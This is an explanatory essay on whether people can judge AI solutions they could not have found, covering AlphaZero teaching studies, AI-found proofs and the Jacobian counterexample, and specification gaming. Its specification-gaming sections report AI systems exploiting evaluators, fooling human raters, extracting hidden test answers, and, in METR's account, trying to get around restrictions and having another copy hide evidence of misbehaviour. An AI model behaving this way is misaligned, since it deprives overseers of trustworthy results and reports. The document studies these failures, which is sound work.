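The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They ended up lower on every measure, although the final differences were not statistically significant when the analysis used a single average score per idea. The fall in effectiveness is easy to explain, since the first judges had to guess whether an idea would work and the later reviewers could see the results. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. The proposals probably made the ideas seem more novel than they were.

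These ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and nobody had tested them before the experts first rated them. We can therefore infer little from the result about an antenna that has already performed well in a simulator. But it suggests that an expert's sense that something is new and promising is a poor way to evaluate it. Across the 43 projects, the scores before and after testing were only weakly correlated in most cases.

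The ideas were also well within human reach. Projects in the original study were meant to take a researcher no more than three months, and participants could nearly always carry them out without changing the central method. The team dropped one other project because its idea was too vague to follow.

### Could anyone have found it in practice?

The sceptic's opponents agree that people designed the whole search space, but deny that this helps an overseer. An engineer who draws the 625-cell grid for a chip has in a sense defined every possible layout. But if she has to decide whether to approve a layout that a machine picked, having drawn the grid doesn't tell her what that layout will do. These opponents consider a solution out of reach if nobody could have found it with the time, money and people available.

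Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof uses many things people "had toyed with", but that they may have lacked the courage, the foresight or the mental capacity to put them together. People can overcome a lack of courage, but if they lacked the mental capacity, the proof may have been out of reach in practice even though many of its ideas were familiar.

It is hard to show that nobody could have found a solution, though. Wood thinks experts could have found the Erdős counterexample. Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, has written a rival 940-page manuscript without AI that claims to prove a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. An earlier attempt of his failed, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, and thezvi notes that Masullo himself says the draft is far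 from ready. If it holds up, people could have proved the hypothesis without AI, though perhaps never by the route the AI took.

Whether people can learn a solution afterwards is easier to test. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says in Fortune (2026) that people understand a result when they have absorbed the idea behind it well enough to work out the result again themselves, which is a demanding standard.

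### What Go and chess players learned

Professional Go players have had years to learn from programs since move 37. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong Go program to evaluate professionals' moves from before and after AlphaGo. The moves improved after AlphaGo. Players also made new moves more often, and those moves became associated with better play. The timing suggests that people learned from the machines, but it doesn't show how much they understood. A player can memorise a program's reply to a common opening without knowing why it works.

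A stronger test uses positions the player has never seen. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran one in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and teach them to grandmasters.

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late in its training.
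2. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. At every step of a line, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers, z. The team looked for another list, v, such that v · z (multiply matching entries and add up the results) is at least as high at each step of the preferred line as in the inferior ones. When the point of a plan is to prevent something, v · z has to be lower instead. Among the lists that satisfied this, they chose the one with the smallest total size, which pushes most entries to zero. They treated v as a candidate concept.
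3. They tested whether a concept was teachable. A weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero trained on positions that illustrate the concept, and the team checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tested whether a concept was new to people, by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct v more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

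At those rates, about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates remain. Some separate evidence also suggested that people could learn something from AlphaZero. In the network layer the team used, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Three of the players had only 12 puzzles per stage and the fourth had 16, so the gains amount to five, three, two and one extra puzzles.

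In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour weakens the position around Black's king, so that in one variation White can give up the queen and still stand better. Provoking pawn moves with a bishop is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues think the queen sacrifice it allows may be new. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before a lesson on this concept, and in two of four new ones afterwards.

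Another concept, which involved gaining space while a pawn down, did not transfer. A grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. The researchers suggest that people give more weight to king safety, and that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the improvement could be due to practice or luck. The scores could also understate what the grandmasters learned, because a move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and they sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but played another.

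Even if all the gains are real, the study shows only that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas can be learned. It doesn't show whether others can't, because the researchers discarded nearly every candidate before a grandmaster saw any, and kept the ones that a student could learn. The discarded candidates may have been useless patterns that fit only one position, or ideas people already had.

### A long proof and a short one

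OpenAI's October proof concerns the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) pictures Riemann's strip as an eight-lane road and the zeros as cars. Riemann conjectured that every car drives along the centre line. The proof shows only that the two outermost lanes are empty. Mathematicians had already shown that a sliver along each edge was empty, but the sliver got narrower further down the road. By 19 October the specialists who had reviewed the proof broadly agreed that it was correct.

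The paper was 49 pages long, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the writing was horrible. A few weeks later, Superinteressante reports, he said that he had managed to summarise the argument in half a page. (Hindustan Times gives the length of the AI's paper as 199 pages. As kwnorton explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, there were two manuscripts, the second with a weaker bound and some human editing, which may account for the difference.)

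If the report is accurate, much of the difficulty in following this proof came from how the model had written it. But Radziwiłł was unusually well prepared to read it, since techniques he had developed with Alexander Dunn contributed to the work. His half page can also leave out anything another specialist already knows, so a graduate student might need a long book to go with it.

The full Riemann proof is also much shorter now. Alpöge's code ran to 17.4 million lines, and five days later Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Alpöge had acknowledged that much of the original was unnecessary. Explaining the proof to people is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the basic argument in 15 steps, but according to Techno-Science's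 *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the 265-page version of his guide still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

Some AI proofs have no comparable summary yet. Life.ru reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose own work benefits from OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, said he did not know whether anyone understands that proof. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on a paper by Claude after two hours. Both may still have short explanations. The quasi-Riemann proof would have looked just as hard to understand before Radziwiłł worked on it, and there is no general way to tell whether a proof that nobody has simplified can be simplified.

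Some things have no short description. Specifying a 625-cell chip layout cell by cell takes 625 yes-or-no answers. Fewer than 2^605 descriptions use 604 answers or fewer, so fewer than one in a million of the 2^625 possible layouts has a description that saves 21 or more answers. But typical layouts are useless, and the ones that work well may have more structure. Even a short description isn't necessarily an explanation. For example, "whatever AlphaZero would play here" picks out a chess move in five words but doesn't explain why the move is good.

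The radio chips from the University of Southern California may be solutions that resist explanation. Their designers can't yet say why the pixel patterns work, though they or their students may find out. But an explanation helps an overseer only if it comes before the overseer has to decide. Even Radziwiłł, one of the people best placed to shorten the quasi-Riemann proof, reportedly took a few weeks to do it.

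## When does an unexpected solution pass the test and miss the purpose?

An overseer who has to decide on a solution before anyone can explain it will probably go by its score. That is reasonable only if the evaluator rewards what people want. The specification, the explicit statement of what a solution must do, usually leaves a lot out, and a search can find a solution that exploits the omissions. Specification gaming means scoring well on the evaluator in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a program that finds good antennas by keeping high-scoring designs will also keep a useless one if a simulator bug gives it a high score.

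### Empty lists and impossible landings

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures used to share stories of this kind by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for such stories on the field's mailing lists and published 32 of the 90 submissions in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

Several cases involve GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by altering the code and keeping the versions that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. A correct repair would have passed the same tests, but when an exploit and a correct solution score equally, the search can settle on the exploit if it finds that first.

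In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, which it read from files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly broken. One program had deleted the files, so the evaluator had nothing to compare against and gave every program full marks.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. A simulator rewarded gentle braking, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions braked with enormous force. The simulator could only store numbers up to a certain size, so a force above that limit could roll over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after its highest reading, and be scored as gentle.

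Feldt became suspicious because a hard problem had turned out to be so easy. That is a useful warning sign, but real discoveries can look suspicious too. Some Go players suspected an operator error when they saw move 37, and Lehman and colleagues give a category of their collection to solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations. The scores in Feldt's experiment looked like those of a brilliant design, and he found the fault by examining the simulator.

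### The options the designer didn't consider

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes the general problem. Let U be the score and V be what the designer actually wants.

1. The designer considers some set of options and works out that one of them, π₁, has the highest expected U.
2. She checks that π₁ is also good according to V, and concludes that a system which maximises U will do something good.
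3. The system searches a larger set. It contains an option π₀ that she never considered, with U(π₀) > U(π₁) but V(π₀) far below V(π₁).

The designer may have correctly judged every option she considered, but she wrongly assumes that the best of them is also the best option the system will consider.

Arbital's simplest example is a system told to produce smiles. Its designer expects it to make people happy, but it could produce far more smiles by turning all the matter it can reach into microscopic smiley faces. In a less fanciful example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in a 2009 talk that an AI should maximise how much better it gets at compressing what it observes. He expected this goal to lead to science and art. A scientific law lets an observer summarise many observations in a short formula.

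Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the system could do better by building a device that encrypts a long string of identical digits and later reveals the key. The string looks random, and the system can't compress it until the key arrives, when the whole string reduces to a few symbols. The system could repeat this indefinitely and would score far more than it could by doing physics.

Arbital suggests that people miss such options because they look for plans that are both normal and good. The poker players who ignored overbets had a similar blind spot, although the option they neglected was a good one. The people who write the evaluator can miss bad solutions because of the same habits that lead experts to miss good ones.

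A designer who discovers an exploit can rule it out, but Arbital warns that the next-best option will often be a similar one. This happened to William Punch, who worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested energy model as the evaluator, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. They patched the model to forbid this, and the next result broke a different law of physics. At that point, Lehman and colleagues report, the physicists ended the collaboration. Patching did eventually work for GenProg, where a wrong answer was easy to recognise and cheap to try again. (Another approach is to permit only approved kinds of plan, instead of banning bad ones as they turn up.)

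### Why a longer search finds more exploits

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator, and every exploit outscores every legitimate candidate. If the search draws n candidates independently, the chance that none is an exploit is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that the winner is an exploit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates | Expected exploits | Chance that the winner is an exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
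| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The evaluator is the same in every row. A team that tests it on ten candidates will probably find that it works well, but if they then use it on 10,000, the winner will almost certainly be an exploit. Rejecting that winner doesn't help much, because the next nine or so candidates are probably exploits too.

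Partial fixes are also disappointing. If the team blocks nine-tenths of the exploits, one candidate in 10,000 is still an exploit. With 10,000 candidates, the chance that an exploit wins falls only to 63%, and searching ten times as many candidates raises it back above 99.99%.

Real searches don't match these assumptions exactly. An exploit may add so little to the score that a very good honest candidate can still score highest. But most of the searches in this report build new candidates from earlier high-scoring ones, so a single exploit can have many descendants. The calculation also treats each candidate as either honest or not, whereas many real outputs earn part of their score through quality and part by exploiting the evaluator.

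*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens in that more gradual case. A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people will prefer. The researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges to label training data for smaller reward models, then selected a language model's answers by the smaller models' scores. At first, stronger selection also improved the answers by the large model's standard. Past a certain point, the smaller models' scores kept rising while the large model's score fell.

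When the language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one the small reward model scored highest, the change in the large model's score roughly followed d(α − βd). Here d measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone by d = α/β. Fortunately, d grows slowly with n, only about doubling as n goes from 10 to 1,000. Bigger reward models and more training data also helped.

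### Modern systems

The programs in the 2018 collection had no information about what their designers meant. Language models learn some of this from human writing, but *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel compiled by Dharna and colleagues, suggests that this knowledge isn't enough to ensure that their solutions serve the intended purpose. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved. The rest come from interviews and publications, and the compilers sometimes asked the original researchers for more detail. They sort the cases into five overlapping groups: superhuman performance, flaws in the reward, flaws in the environment, systems built on large general-purpose models, and scientific discovery.

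In a 2024 project, Klissarov and colleagues rewarded an agent playing NetHack, a computer game set in a dungeon, for what a language model rated as progress. They tested whether the agent could find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and it passed in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. When they examined how it played, they found that it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. To a hallucinating player, each monster's appearance keeps changing to that of another monster at random. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the evaluator recorded a success.

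Earlier methods had not found this exploit in the same environment. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance made the agent explore further and reach rarer parts of the game. If so, an evaluator that worked for weaker systems may fail for a stronger one, as the one in the table does when n increases.

Another 2024 project, ACES, aimed to build a collection of programming puzzles that covered every combination of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles, and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. In one test, the first model began adding comments that described its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. The collection looked varied, but most of the puzzles were trivial. Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by showing the labelling model only the solution's code, without the comments.

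Reward models have similar weaknesses. Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues built a system to help developers find a language model's weak points by searching for prompts that make it give unsafe answers. A reward model estimated how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search moved towards prompts so unlike the reward model's training data that the reward model began to classify safe answers as unsafe, and the system's archive filled up with prompts that didn't produce unsafe answers. The team switched to a judge that compares answers with one another, which was harder for the search to exploit.

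An earlier OpenAI team that included Paul Christiano accidentally trained a language model for too long against a reward model for positive sentiment. The language model then steered every story anyone tested towards a wedding party. In at least one case it ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Christiano suspects that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and scored weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events.

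A solution can also fool human evaluators. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that large general-purpose models "supercharge" these failures. Their anecdotes show that the failures persist, but not how common they are, because people collect surprising stories. The 2018 collection has the same limitation. The NetHack case is better evidence for the stronger claim because the researchers could compare the agent with earlier methods in the same environment.

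### When the solution really works

Some solutions do what the evaluator measures but are still unacceptable. In one project, researchers trained a controller for the magnetic coils that hold plasma inside an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the control strategy was new, but asked the researchers never to use it again. The researchers removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

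The plasma really was stable, and no simulator bug was involved. The engineers had left something out of the specification because it was so obvious to them. The overseers caught the problem because they knew which coils were in use and what they could withstand. It would be much harder to spot a similar omission in the specification for a radio chip whose designers can't explain why its pattern of metal works.

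Sometimes the purpose itself is open to interpretation. Batra and colleagues wanted to find as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move, and they classified each by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a value near zero was impossible. After they removed a rule that ended the trial when the robot fell, it dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. This is a discovery if the purpose is to catalogue possible movements, but anyone who wanted a robot that walks would call the same movement, with the same measurements, cheating.

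### Tightening AlphaEvolve's scores

AlphaEvolve has produced both mathematical discoveries and exploits. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of 67 problems. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments, in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

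One source of loopholes was a "leaky verifier", which checks a condition only approximately. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that dips below zero only between those points passes, and the search will favour it if the dips improve its score. The gravitational-wave search had the same problem when it tested too few frequencies. Another source was cheap language models, which gave unreliable answers. Georgiev and colleagues also found that the search sometimes settled on stable but trivial solutions, and they had to design the evaluator to avoid these.

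Their work on Kakeya sets illustrates how much checking a result may need. The problem is set in a finite space with p points along each axis, where p is prime, and the goal is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction.

The mathematicians scored each construction on many large primes, so that one that worked for only a few would score badly. When a construction looked good, they asked a second AI system, Deep Think, to derive a formula for its size and prove it. They then compared the formula with the computed sizes. In three dimensions, they also had a third system, AlphaProof, turn a proof into a form that a computer can check step by step. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so they checked the proof by hand.

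The later checks matter because AlphaEvolve optimised its constructions for the score on the test primes, not for the proof. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), on other work with AlphaEvolve, likewise treats its output as conjectures or sketches of proofs. The mathematician still has to check that the score reflects the intended problem and prove that the result holds beyond the cases tested.

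Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, written for AlphaEvolve users, recommends first checking whether a program runs and is permitted to run, and giving it a score such as −10,000 if it fails. *Reward hacking prevention*, also from Google Cloud, covers rules that the evaluator enforces by subtracting points. If breaking a rule adds five points to a design's score and the penalty subtracts three, the search will favor designs that break it, so the user should make the penalty much larger. When a score combines several goals, AlphaEvolve may optimize for one and neglect the others, and users may need two or three trial runs to find weights that prevent this. This advice helps with rules the user has thought of, but it would not have prevented the problem with the fusion reactor's coils.

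### How capable is a model that cheats?

Specification gaming also makes it harder to find out what an AI system can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

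METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. Using its standard setup, METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its own documentation for the model.

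METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores those attempts. If METR counts them as failures, which is its usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon is more than 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

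None of these rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

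METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on confidential information. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get around restrictions or to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that these problems were so easy to see, because it suggests OpenAI would notice worse ones too. But METR might become more worried if a future model shows much less of this behaviour, since that model may have learned to avoid detection.

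Something similar happened in a far simpler system. Charles Ofria, one of the contributors to the 2018 collection, studied small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that outpaced its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying whenever they received those inputs. When he made the inputs match the normal environment, some programs randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that sped up copying, so they often passed the test anyway. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent while the programs ran in their normal environment. METR thinks outsiders can't rule out such evasion in a language model by testing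 it before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

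## Is a solution easier to check than to find?

Robert Feldt's simulator gave top scores to impossible landings because it checked too little. A more thorough check helps an overseer only if she has the time and resources to do it, which usually means that it must take much less work than finding the solution. Many AI researchers believe that checking is that much easier. They often appeal to computer science, which has a precise way to describe the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking one.

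### Answers that come with a certificate

Suppose a courier has 40 parcels to deliver and wants to know whether any route is shorter than 100 km. There are about 8 × 10^47 possible orders for the stops, too many to try. But if someone finds a short enough route, the courier can check it by adding up the distances. The route is a certificate, meaning extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer without repeating the search.

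NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a certificate that is short and quick to check. "Short" and "quick" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A no answer need not have such a certificate. If every route is longer than 100 km, nobody knows of a short document that would always prove this to the courier.

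P is the class of problems that a computer can solve within the same kind of time limit without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. A computer can check the two primes in a split second by multiplying them, but finding them from their product is practically impossible.

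An overseer would learn little about a particular case even from a proof that P ≠ NP. The proof would mean that for some problems in NP, every program exceeds the time limit on some inputs. The courier's problem with 40 addresses might still be easy to solve. A proof that P = NP could be equally unhelpful, because a method that takes n^100 steps counts as "quick" but needs more than 10^30 steps when n is 2.

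The alignment researcher John Wentworth raises a more basic objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP consists, by definition, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP means only that when checking is easy, finding can be harder. One reader replies that for a fixed question, checking can never be harder than finding, because the checker could run the finder's method. That is true of two computers with the same program, but it doesn't help an overseer much if the method belongs to an AI system she has no reason to trust.

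Outside computer science, whether a solution is easier to check than to find varies from task to task. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that a sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as doing the addition. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparation can make checking easier, as when programmers write a good set of tests before they see the code. Wei also expects AI to improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, because training requires an evaluator. If he is right, people will be able to check many of the earliest solutions that they would not have conceived themselves.

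### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 mathematics supplied an unusually clean example. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. With three numbers, such a map moves every point in space to some other point. (The conjecture allows complex numbers, but the example below needs only ordinary fractions.)

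The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks a tiny volume around a point, with a minus sign if it also turns the volume into its mirror image. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map doesn't merge a point with its close neighbours. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first one, which means that the first map doesn't merge any two points, however far apart they are.

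Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the question in 1939, 87 years before it was answered, although *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) traces the statement to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus. SciTechDaily reports that many people, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed proofs that each contained a subtle error.

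On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It fitted into a post on X. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the formula. With x, y and z as the inputs and a, b and c as the outputs, it is:

- a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
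- c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The check has two steps.

1. Compute the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see at the point (0, 0, 0), because very close to it the map is roughly a = z, b = y, c = 2x. That swaps two directions, which produces a mirror image, and doubles one of them. Further away, the algebra is longer, but every term containing x, y or z cancels.
2. Substitute three points: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The map sends all of them to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, at (1, −3/2, 13/2) both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. So a = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, b = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

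This map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because the map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains. The two-dimensional case is still open.

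Tao calls the verification "extremely quick" but says the formula looks like a massive miracle. The determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 coefficients that all need to be zero, while the map's three polynomials, each of degree seven in three variables, have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each). Finding such a map by brute force therefore looked very unlikely.

Arno van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, shows how a person could have found the counterexample. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and heard about the counterexample from a former student. His method uses the fact that if a map can be undone, none of its components factorises. He chose x + x²y + x³z as one component, which equals x(1 + xy + x²z), so no map containing it could be undone. He then only had to find two other components that made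 the determinant constant.

He assumed that both were linear in z, set the unwanted parts of the determinant to zero one after another, and took the simplest option whenever he had a choice. This left one unknown, λ, which had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, so λ = −2/3. The resulting map is Alpöge's with its coordinates rescaled.

This makes the counterexample unanticipated but intelligible. The reconstruction doesn't show that it was easy to find, though. Van den Essen got his starting point from Alpöge's formula, which also has a component that factorises. Even with that hint, he at first assumed that a three-dimensional counterexample containing the simpler polynomial x + x²y was too much to hope for, but one does exist. The search is much harder for someone who doesn't know whether there is anything to find. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro also had a hint when it worked on a related problem, the Gaussian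 Moments Conjecture. According to *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), its user first told it about the Jacobian disproof and asked if this second conjecture could also fail in some small case, and the model then produced a counterexample.

Mathematicians could accept Alpöge's result before anyone had explained it. A geometric explanation came within days, and *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) uses it to build more counterexamples in three, four and five dimensions.

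### Where checking gets harder

The counterexample was easy to check because it concerned a single formula. A proof of the conjecture would have had to cover every polynomial map, and the attempts by Segre and Gröbner show how easily a mistake in such a proof can go unnoticed.

Safety claims tend to be harder to check because they cover every case. One failing input shows that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none requires ruling out failure on every input. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years, so engineers have to test a sample or find an argument that covers all the inputs together.

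Checking code is easier when someone else points out the bugs, though the overseer still can't be sure there are no others. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people would struggle to find the subtle bugs in a large program written by a language model, but could much more easily judge whether a bug reported by another model was real. A reader of Wentworth's post objects that fixing reported problems one by one never establishes that the code does exactly what its users want.

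There is also a proven limit on checking software, called Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

The proof starts with the question of whether a program ever stops. If a program H could always answer this correctly, someone could write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite of what H predicts. When D runs on its own text, H's prediction about D must be wrong, so H cannot exist.

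Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever emails out a secret file. To learn whether a program P stops, an engineer could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then emails the file. It sends the file only if P stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether P stops, which H cannot do. Similar constructions work for other properties of behaviour.

Wentworth uses the same example to argue that checking can be harder than finding, because anyone can write a program that stops, but no procedure can tell whether every program will. Several readers consider this comparison unfair because it compares writing one program with judging all of them. One likens it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is very hard to judge, but a 12-inch pile is easy to make, so the customer can just ask for a taller one. Likewise, an overseer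 can reject any program if she can't tell that it will stop, and ask for one with no loops or recursive calls, which certainly will.

Wentworth replies that this works less well against an adversary, who will look for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't. Rice's theorem doesn't establish how common such programs are. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, so in practice overseers are limited more often by time than by the theorem.

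Another reader suggests a better example, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Such a number is easy to produce by multiplying two large primes, but someone who sees only the product would have to factorise it to check that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if the producer also supplies the primes, which serve as a certificate that the answer is correct. How easily people can check an AI system's answer therefore depends heavily on whether the system supplies a certificate with it.

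Some claims can't come with a certificate because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Even a long trial covers only the people who take part and the outcomes the researchers measure.

A solution can also be hard to check when nobody has written down the goal. In a discussion under his later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines choosing the fridge that is best for him by his own long-term values. If an AI system gave him a proof that one particular fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made correct assumptions about those values. A reader objects that this isn't a computational problem at all, let alone a hard one. That seems right, but the buyer still has nothing to check the answer against.

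### Would people be able to check an AI system's plans?

Alignment researchers disagree about how typical these hard cases are. Yudkowsky is the most pessimistic. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, makes roughly the following argument about plans powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems.

1. If people could make such a plan themselves, they could carry it out now.
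2. A machine's plan will therefore rely on things that the machine has worked out and people don't know.
3. People won't be able to trace all the consequences of such a plan.
4. So they can't make sure that it is safe before they carry it out.

The first step is doubtful, because people may lack the labour a plan requires rather than the knowledge. A project might be out of reach only because it needs 100,000 experiments and nobody can run that many, even though any competent laboratory could check them. The Jacobian counterexample also shows that people can sometimes check a result that relies on something they didn't know. But that counterexample is a formula, which has no side effects, and the conjecture made clear in advance exactly what it had to do. A scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could pass every small trial and still disrupt rainfall a decade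 later. Yudkowsky's conclusion is much more plausible for plans like this one.

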